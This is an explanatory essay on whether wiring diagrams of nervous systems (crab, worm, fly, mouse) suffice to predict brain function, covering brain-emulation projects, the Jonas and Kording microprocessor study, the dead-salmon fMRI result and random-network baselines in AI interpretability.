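The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It generates a slow chewing rhythm and the faster pyloric rhythm. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers worked out its wiring by putting electrodes into pairs of cells and checking whether activity in one affected the other. Their diagram therefore shows whether each connection excites or inhibits, which can't be seen directly with a microscope.

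The diagram explains the order in which the cells fire. *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* describes how three pacemaker neurons drive the pyloric rhythm and repeatedly inhibit two other types of neuron, which fire in the gaps. But the diagram does not give the strengths of the connections or the electrical properties of the cells, which vary between healthy animals. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, puts the variation at two- to sixfold for many of the important ones, and suggests that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution.

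In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell pyloric circuit, with different cells and connection strengths, to see how many would produce a realistic rhythm. About 450,000 did. The 2026 study *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* found similarly wide variation in a set of model circuits whose cells fired in the same order. Seven of the circuits' 15 adjustable quantities ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

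Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues showed in 2002 that a model neuron built from the averages of several working neurons may not work, so a brain simulation built from average measurements could fail for the same reason. Knowing the connections precisely may not help enough either. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a model in which a circuit's rhythm survives changes in connection strength better than changes in the currents inside each cell, and a wiring diagram doesn't include those currents.

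Even in one animal, a circuit can produce several rhythms with the same connections, because chemicals called neuromodulators can change how strongly its cells affect each other and how readily they fire. Marder found that dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators alter the ganglion's activity. When she started out, most neuroscientists assumed that a circuit's connections fixed its output, as *Women in Neuroscience* recounts.

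### The worm's map and what it leaves out

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after cutting worms into thousands of slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and tracing the cells by hand. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the original connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. It had a major gap among the neurons along the worm's belly, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*.

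Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the map before it was published to look up which cells lie between the worm's touch sensors and its muscles. They killed some of those cells with a laser and found which ones the worm needs to back away from a touch on the head. The map narrowed down the candidates, but they still needed the experiment. Nobody could work out the worm's behaviour from the map alone, just as a complete wiring map was not enough to explain the computer chip that Jonas and Kording studied.

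A map like this lacks at least four kinds of information. It shows how many synapses join two cells, but that number is only a rough guide to the strength of the connection. It doesn't show directly whether the connection excites or inhibits, so researchers have to infer this from the chemicals the cells use. It also leaves out neuromodulators and how each cell responds to its inputs.

A wiring diagram that leaves out the strength of synapses may not show whether activity in a circuit will fade or grow. Suppose two cells excite each other, each through ten synapses, and each synapse passes on 9% of the sender's activity. Every trip from one cell to the other multiplies the activity by 0.9, so after ten trips only 35% is left. If the wiring stays the same but each synapse passes on 11%, every trip multiplies the activity by 1.1, and after ten trips it has grown to 259% of its original level.

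### Poking the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons, which the wiring map doesn't show. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. In 113 worms, they activated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched how the others in the head responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, a signal reliably passed from the first neuron to the second in 1,310 pairs, about 6% of those tested.

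The researchers then simulated the same experiment with the connectome. They took connection strengths from synapse counts, inferred their signs from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about the cells. The simulation was partly right. Pairs of neurons that it predicted would respond strongly did respond more than others, and directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other.

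But the overall fit was poor. Randi and colleagues measured it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average response. The simulation scored below 0. They then used a program to find the best strengths and signs for the existing connections, but the fit was still poor. Many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no detectable effect, and some unconnected pairs responded strongly.

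This is partly because neurons also communicate outside synapses, by releasing chemicals called neuropeptides that drift through the tissue to cells with the right receptors. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many cells responded when the researchers activated it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, several of these responses shrank or vanished. Randi and colleagues found 53 other pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way, sometimes in less than a second.

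The disagreement may be smaller in a healthy, moving worm. The researchers had immobilised the animals, and the engineered strain was already sluggish. Their simulation also relied on guesses about the cells that could be wrong. But the worm's nervous system was the best mapped in the world, and 37 years after the map was published, the researchers could not use it to predict which neurons would respond to which. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than any model based on anatomy.

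Simulations of the worm have improved since then, partly because researchers now have such measurements to match. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, compares its model's core neurons with the atlas. Another model, BAAIWorm, puts a detailed nervous system in a simulated body, which wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour and warns against calling it a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

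### A fly brain that runs on wiring

In 2024 Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues published the first connectome of an entire adult fruit fly brain, in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Deep learning programs traced the neurons through electron microscope images of one female's brain, and a large community corrected their mistakes. The map has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections between pairs of cells, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

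Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an earlier version of the wiring diagram, with 127,400 neurons, into a working simulation using almost no further information. They modeled every cell the same simple way. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts, rises or falls when other cells fire, and drifts back to rest. At −45 millivolts the cell fires and resets. One cell's effect on another is proportional to the number of synapses between them, and whether it raises or lowers the voltage depends on the first cell's chemical transmitter, as predicted from images. With these settings, a resting cell fires if pulses arrive through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once. The only number the researchers could adjust was the strength per synapse.

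The researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, and activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that lifts the fly's mouthparts. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, that motor neuron became active in only one of 100 simulations. They then compared the model with live flies, using light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and ten did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

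Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were correct. That figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because most of the 106 cell types have no effect on the mouthparts, and always answering "no effect" would have been correct for 87% of them. Excluding the tests of those cell types, accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model that treats every neuron alike. The model also predicted that one class of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low levels of salt, would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

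The model got some inhibitory cells wrong because its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them has no effect. It also failed on a cell type that seems to work through neuropeptides. Both circuits that Shiu and colleagues tested, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, run fairly directly from the senses to an action. A circuit that stores information or compares it over time would be a harder test.

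### Wiring plus a task

To detect motion, a fly has to compare what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the fly's motion pathways with 45,669 neurons of 64 types, connected as in the real animal. They did not know how fast each type reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of its synapses, which left 734 unknown numbers. They set these by training the network with backpropagation to estimate movement in video clips.

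The researchers trained 50 such networks without any recordings from flies, then compared the results with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. The networks' typical prediction of this preference was right for all 32 cell types where biologists know the answer. The networks also correctly predicted that the cells known as T4 and T5 detect motion, which biologists had found by experiment.

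Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Networks with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the light and dark preferences well, but did badly on the direction of motion. Trained networks that specified only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, predicted neural activity poorly.

But good performance on the task did not show how the circuit works. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. In the 50 networks, it preferred upward motion in some, downward motion in others, and neither in the rest. The average errors of the first two groups were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than 0.4%. A recording from that one cell type would be enough to rule out the wrong group and correct the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into it.

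Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in general. They used one artificial network as a stand-in for a brain and trained a second to match its behaviour. The second network was given the first one's connections but not the properties of its cells, and it often learned the task with quite different internal activity. In a talk listed on World Wide, Beiran explains that recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. A wiring map alone is therefore not enough, but neuroscientists may not need to record from every cell.

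Wiring maps are more informative for sparsely connected networks. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks whose activity they already knew. When only 10% of possible connections existed, a copy trained with the same wiring closely matched the original's activity, with a typical correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation was 0.38, because many more connection strengths were unknown. Real brains are sparsely connected, which should make their maps more informative.

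Princeton's Sebastian Seung has tried to predict what cells do from the fly's wiring diagram without any training. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (2024), he infers from the map that six cell types probably detect the orientation of lines and edges, much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats. This is a specific prediction about cells that physiologists have not yet recorded from.

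### Does the real wiring matter?

Researchers compare a simulation that uses the animal's wiring with a scrambled version to show that the wiring is what makes it work. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found a flaw in the usual comparison. Researchers adjust the unmeasured properties of the cells until the simulation works with the real wiring, then run the scrambled wiring with the same settings, so the scrambled version may do worse only because the settings were not tuned for it.

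Liu repeated such comparisons in three fly circuits, first tuning each wiring separately and then, where data allowed, restricting the settings to ones that fit measurements from flies. Liu still found that the fly's internal compass needs its real wiring to keep a stable sense of direction, and that learning works better when separate dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment. But another result reversed in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells. One set of real connections was 0.09 more accurate than scrambled ones, even with separate tuning, but 0.09 less accurate with realistic settings. At the most realistic setting, the model with real wiring could not learn at all. Since flies do learn, something else in the model must be wrong.

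The model of Lappalainen and colleagues has had similar scrutiny. *FlyHack* (2026) examines how much conclusions about its mechanisms depend on the choice of trained network, comparison model and intervention, and Liu reports that the trained network and the intervention do affect them. The maps also contain errors. According to *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do, enough to break models trained on one of them.

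In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported the most ambitious test so far in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and simulated 172,433 neurons with the settings of Shiu's model. They connected the network to a virtual body and had the simulated fly search for odor sources in nine walled arenas. It reached 95% of the 32 sources. With scrambled connections it reached 18%, and it reached 2% when the researchers replayed the original leg commands with its senses switched off.

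However, a fixed rule written by the researchers turned the activity of the leg neurons into steps, so the network controlled where the virtual fly went but not how it walked. Stronger signals to the legs on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas activating the same steering neurons in a real fly turns it towards that side. The scrambled network also had to use settings from a model tuned on real wiring, which is the problem that Liu describes.

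The researchers had also listed 15 pathways whose function biologists already know and set a pass mark for each in advance. Seven passed outright. One failure involved the escape reflex, in which a large neuron triggers a jump. In real flies an electrical connection helps carry this signal, but the map does not show it. In the simulated sense of smell, an odour activated 68% of the neurons that should encode it, compared with 5–10% in real flies. To get a realistic response, the researchers had to weaken one class of synapses to 15% of its mapped strength.

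A complete map can also contain far more than a given behaviour needs. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) confirmed that a simulated fly walking circuit, which other researchers had cut down to 148 neurons, still produces the rhythm. Only three of the 148 are interneurons, which link the inputs to the motor neurons, and removing any one of the three stops the circuit from working. Finding such a small core is a step towards explaining the behaviour, though Mahdavi and colleagues stress that the result holds for the simulator and may not hold for the fly.

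### The "uploaded" fly

On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, he wrote that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, and that the result had "91% behavior accuracy". In Shiu's study, 91% is the share of predictions about specific neurons and reflexes that were correct, so it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Andregg acknowledged that the map contained no motor neurons for the body and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

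Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They used reinforcement learning to train another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, other researchers explain that a random network might work as well as the worm's, because training can find something useful in almost any rich pattern of activity. Eon had also used reinforcement learning to connect the parts of its virtual fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

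Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation of that person's brain would have the memory or report that it was gone.

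A survey of the field finds that brain mapping has advanced faster than the recording of brain activity. The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded every pulse from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Data on structure and activity from the same individual are very rare, and predicting function from structure remains an unsolved problem. The survey estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

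*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting the missing numbers from better images. New microscopes can show which molecules sit at each synapse, as well as where the synapse is. If researchers measured how thousands of synapses and cells behave and then imaged the same ones, a neural network model could learn to predict behaviour from images. Those training data do not yet exist. The group suggests starting with the retina and accepts that if the method fails there, the programme fails. It might fail because some of what matters, such as a cell's recent history, may leave no visible trace.

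### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the activity of all its neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published something close to this (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Researchers had shown videos to a mouse while recording from more than 70,000 neurons in its visual cortex, then cut the same tissue into about 28,000 slices and imaged them with electron microscopes. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* reports that the reconstruction contains about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses.

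Because the recordings and the map come from the same animal, researchers could compare what neurons respond to with how they connect. In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that neurons that respond to similar features tend to connect to each other, even across different layers and visual areas. The proximity of axons and dendrites alone did not explain this. Artificial recurrent networks that the group trained on a simple classification task developed a similar pattern.

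That is a real finding about how the cortex is organised, but it only shows which connections are more likely. Nobody has run the cubic millimetre as a program to simulate vision, as Shiu and Minnick did for the fly's senses. The cube holds roughly one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain, and many of the axons that bring signals into it start elsewhere. The network that best predicts its neurons' responses learned from recordings, and is open to Serre and Pavlick's objection that it predicts the responses without revealing the mechanism.

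### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project with IBM to build a detailed simulation of a small column of rat cortex on a supercomputer. He did not want to wait for complete maps, so he planned to measure samples of each type of cell and connection and fill in the rest with general rules. At a TED conference in Oxford in 2009, he said his team could build a human brain in ten years.

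In January 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project as one of two flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. A few months earlier, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had won the ImageNet competition with a neural network trained on two graphics cards.

Many neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start, and in 2014 they protested publicly. The project's leaders had dropped research on cognition from its core programme, which left even less room for experiments on what brains do. In July more than 150 researchers signed an open letter to the Commission, criticising the project's narrow aims and its management and threatening a boycott. Hundreds more signed later. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 paper on dopamine and prediction errors, called the goal of a large-scale simulation of the human brain "radically premature".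 Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent criticised the project in a *Nature* article titled "Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?"

A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The project dissolved the three-man executive board that included Markram and turned towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools.

Later that year the Blue Brain team published its simulation of a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. Christof Koch and Michael Buice, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, considered it the most complete simulation of a piece of brain to date. Critics said it had not explained anything the cortex does. The simulated tissue had no eyes, whiskers or task, so it was hard to say what a correct result would be.

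The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain, after spending about €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU. It produced a detailed atlas with more than 200 brain areas, an online research platform called EBRAINS, new kinds of brain-inspired computer and thousands of papers. One group built simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures, and tested the method in a clinical trial with more than 350 patients.

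Defenders of the project judge it by these results. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016, and many colleagues have argued that shared data and computing have laid the groundwork for a decade of digital brain research. This is a fair defence of the project Europe ended up with, and the tools may well outlast the controversy, but it doesn't vindicate the promise made in 2009. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024 and passed its models to a non-profit institute.

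Kording and colleagues, who also want to build simulations from the bottom up, think Blue Brain produced a great deal of modelling software before there were enough measurements to check the models' parameters. Computing power has since become less of an obstacle. They cite a 2025 simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The parameters that still need measuring are the same ones that Marder found to vary between healthy crabs.

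### What experts expected in 2012–13

While the Commission was choosing its flagships, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people invited, 170 took part. Müller and Bostrom asked them which research approaches might contribute most to creating such machines, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

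| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37% |
| Large-scale datasets | 36% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29% |

Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets have together driven progress since then. Each had substantial support among respondents, but slightly more expected help from algorithms discovered in the brain. Cognitive science, the study of how minds process information, had the most support, but so far it has contributed much less than any of those three.

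Opinions about copying the brain differed sharply between the groups Müller and Bostrom surveyed. At two conferences on human-level AI and its effects, 46% of respondents chose whole-brain emulation. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, only 29 replied, and none of them chose it.

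## Neuroscience methods tested on a computer chip

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether their methods of analysis give the right answer. Jonas and Kording could, because they tested those methods on a computer chip that engineers completely understand. They also had better data than any neuroscientist has on a brain, including a full wiring diagram and the state of every part at every moment, and they could break any part they chose.

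### The Most Important Component

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) took its idea from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002). Lazebnik studied how cells die, and worried that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. A mathematics teacher had advised him to test any method on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists investigating a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

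In his story, a lucky researcher finds that the music stops without a long metal rod, and names it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that the radio needs a graphite part, not the rod. Some radios turn out to need the rod and others the graphite part. Somebody then discovers that a switch determines which one is needed, and names it the Undoubtedly Most Important Component. In an ordinary radio, these would be the FM aerial, the AM aerial and the switch between them. Each experiment is sound, but none of the researchers has learned that the radio receives two kinds of signal.

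Removing parts from a radio can help to find a burnt-out component. It won't help if the radio is silent because its adjustable parts have the wrong settings, since those parts look the same and have the same connections whatever their settings.

### How the chip works

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. The Atari games console used a nearly identical version. An earlier project had dissolved the casing of several chips in sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced the wires, much as neuroscientists trace neurons. This produced a connectome of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and a simulator accurate enough to run the original games.

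The chip's "behaviours" were three of these games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording recorded ten seconds of each game as it started up.

Engineering students learn how this kind of chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, such as one to add the contents of two registers. Registers are small stores that hold the numbers in use. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that make the arithmetic unit add the two numbers and store the result. The chip then fetches the next instruction. Every game is a long sequence of these steps.

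The arithmetic unit adds eight-digit binary numbers using one-digit adders. Given 1 and 1, a one-digit adder produces 0 and carries 1 to the next column. Each adder is made of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only if both its inputs are 1. Each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation links Marr's three levels: the sum the chip has to compute, the carrying procedure, and the silicon. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead towards this explanation.

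### A Donkey Kong transistor

They started with the wiring. In earlier work they had written a program that sorts cells into types by how they connect, and had run it on the part of the chip that contains three registers. It found one group of transistors that hold a stored digit, others that mostly turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another that controls how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These groups reflect real patterns in the circuit, but the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and nobody could work out from the groups that the chip follows instructions.

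Next, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

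The chip's designers can't have set any transistors aside for Donkey Kong, because the Apple I used the chip in 1976, five years before the game existed. But if the chip were an animal, it would be tempting to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

Suppose a transistor belongs to a circuit that shifts the digits of a number one place to the left. If Donkey Kong uses this operation before drawing its first frame and the other two programs don't, damaging the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. But the transistor helps shift digits in any program that uses the operation.

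The label also depends on which games the experimenters compare. If Jonas and Kording had left out Space Invaders, any of the 200 transistors in the table that both it and Donkey Kong need would have looked specific to Donkey Kong. They thought they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition, because they could then have identified the parts that add.

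### Signals that look like a brain's

For the remaining analyses, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse. They plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells with bars at different angles. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness of a pixel. The tuning probably arises because both the picture and the chip's operations change from one stage of a game to the next.

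The researchers then looked for correlations between transistors. Most pairs showed little or none, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But the combined patterns of 64 transistors were very different from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same mix of weak pairwise correlations and strong overall structure in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact. The chip's interactions are very simple and still produce very similar statistics, so we can infer little from these statistics about the kind of system that produced them.

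Electrodes in the brain can also pick up the summed activity of many nearby cells, called the local field potential. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within several regions of the chip. The regions had different rhythms, and the signal's strength at different frequencies roughly followed a power law. Many researchers treat such a power law as a sign that a system has organised itself to sit on the border between order and disorder, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation.

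A method called Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another, beyond what the second signal's own past provides. Applied to the regional averages, it correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told which results were wrong.

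The last analysis used dimensionality reduction, which describes many signals as mixtures of a few underlying ones, to reduce the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six components. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some of the six followed the clock that keeps the chip's parts in step, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals matter to the chip, so this analysis arguably came closest to success, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. And Jonas and Kording could identify the signals only because they already had the list of 25, and they had chosen six components because that number gave the most interpretable results.

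### Is a chip a fair test?

A small team designed the 6502 over a few years, whereas brains evolve and learn. The chip is brittle, since damage to any one of 44% of its transistors stops every game. Brains are more redundant, and one region can sometimes take over from another. Jonas and Kording acknowledged these differences, but most of them should have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of component, no random noise and a clear architecture. Redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, because removing a part that does important work may have no visible effect. Tuning curves may suit brains better if brain areas are more specialised than areas of the chip, though Jonas and Kording suspected that some of this specialisation is an illusion.

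The choice of behaviour is a more serious weakness. The study only looked at games starting up, which uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording did not run simpler programs of their own, because neuroscientists cannot load a program into an animal. But neuroscientists can control what an animal sees and does, and much of Hubel and Wiesel's success came from varying one property of a stimulus at a time. With similar control over the chip, someone might have found the adder. Jonas and Kording described their study as a check on the "naïve use" of these methods.

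Neuroscientists have also made discoveries with these methods, especially when they designed an experiment to decide between specific explanations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment from 2016. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on each side of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Researchers tested whether the two sides work separately, back each other up or depend on each other. When they briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

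Silencing is a kind of lesion, so this method resembles the one that appeared to reveal Donkey Kong transistors. But here the researchers were choosing between a few possible answers, and they picked interventions that would give different results depending on which answer was right. Jonas and Kording similarly concluded that they could have searched for adders in the chip if they had known it contained them.

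### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay argued that artificial neural networks would be a better test than a chip, because their units resemble neurons more than transistors do and nobody designed the solutions they learn. Lindsay also saw an advantage in nobody knowing those solutions in advance, since knowing the answer may guide researchers towards it.

When the right answer isn't known, a researcher has to test an analysis by using it to predict the outcome of a new experiment. Suppose a network reads handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise. If the analysis is right, deleting the noise patterns should help the network read the digits. Lindsay proposed grading each method by whether it produces uninterpretable results, vague intuitions, testable ideas, or ideas that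 experiments confirm. Researchers would choose the methods and networks beforehand and publish every result, including failures. The 2022 paper was a plan and reported no new tests.

The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes a test in which Lindsay's team studied an image-recognition network. They found units that fired only when certain objects were present, like the hypothetical brain cell that responds only to your grandmother. But when they traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to recognise things. Other studies that Lindsay reviews found that networks with more selective units sometimes perform worse.

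Lesions have been more informative in artificial neural networks. Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained a network to identify 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Disabling some units harmed its recognition of either faces or objects but not both, whereas damaging an early layer harmed both equally. The researchers knew of no evidence for a food area in the brain, so they did not expect a similar separation for food, but a network trained on food developed that separation too. Other teams have since found food areas in the human brain.

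It makes more sense to speak of a face unit in this network than of a Donkey Kong transistor, because training can devote units to faces. But the lesions only show where the network handles faces, and Jonas and Kording considered locating a function barely a first step towards understanding.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Random noise can also look like a discovery. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in the blood. The researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A type of analysis common at the time found apparently active spots in the salmon's brain.

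The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the analysis tests each one for a difference between looking at photographs and resting. Random noise passes such a test, at the threshold of 0.001, about once in a thousand times. But the search covered 8,064 voxels, so about eight should have passed by chance, and 16 did. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be:

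1 − 0.999^8064 = 99.97%

The researchers ignored any cluster of fewer than three voxels, a common precaution. This did not remove enough false positives, because they tend to clump, since neighbouring voxels have similar noise.

The solution is to require stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false positive by the number of tests. With a 5% risk and 8,064 voxels, the threshold for each voxel is about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections and found no active voxels, even when they raised the permitted error rate to 25%. In a longer account of the experiment, they reported that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 made some such correction, but only 9 of 42 at one conference session did.

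### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, AI's closest equivalent to a dead salmon. These methods include sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features, and methods for finding circuits.

The paper's own experiments used probes, which are small programs trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained probes to tell from each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, whether a review was positive or negative. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but by the researchers' statistical test, no layer was distinguishable from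 the random copies. The probes' success therefore did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

The test counts the random copies that do at least as well as the trained model, adds one and divides by 101. If 20 copies do as well, the result is 21/101, or 0.21, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Random networks can do well because they still turn different words into different numbers, and the probe itself can learn that the numbers for "wonderful" go with good reviews. Correcting for the number of tests was enough for the salmon but would not help here, because the probes really do beat guessing by a wide margin.

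Some findings survive the comparison. BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies when probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. In another experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activity as it processed their names. This time the researchers kept the numbers the model had learned for each word and randomised only the layers that process them. The word numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly but reliably better than the random ones by the end, so the model seems to learn something about geography beyond the individual words.

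Neuroscientists can use baselines in a similar way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) considers neural recordings from an experiment in which a limb is bumped. The limb's response depends partly on its state before the bump, so the useful question is whether the neurons carry information about the response beyond what measurements of that state provide.

Even a good baseline cannot help researchers choose between explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny circuit whose workings we know. Its input is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the circuit still works, so A seems to explain it, but switching off A instead makes B seem to be the explanation. A researcher who damaged one part at a time to find out which ones the circuit needs would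 conclude that neither mattered.

When the input is 0, forcing either A or B to be 1 makes the output 1, which rules out explanations that involve only one of them. The interventions to try are obvious in this circuit, but researchers studying a large network usually don't know where its backup routes are or when it uses them.

### Decodable but unused, important but misunderstood

Researchers who can decode information from a system may wrongly assume that the system uses it. Hu and colleagues point out that neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their task. The chip's brightness-tuned transistors could have misled researchers in the same way.

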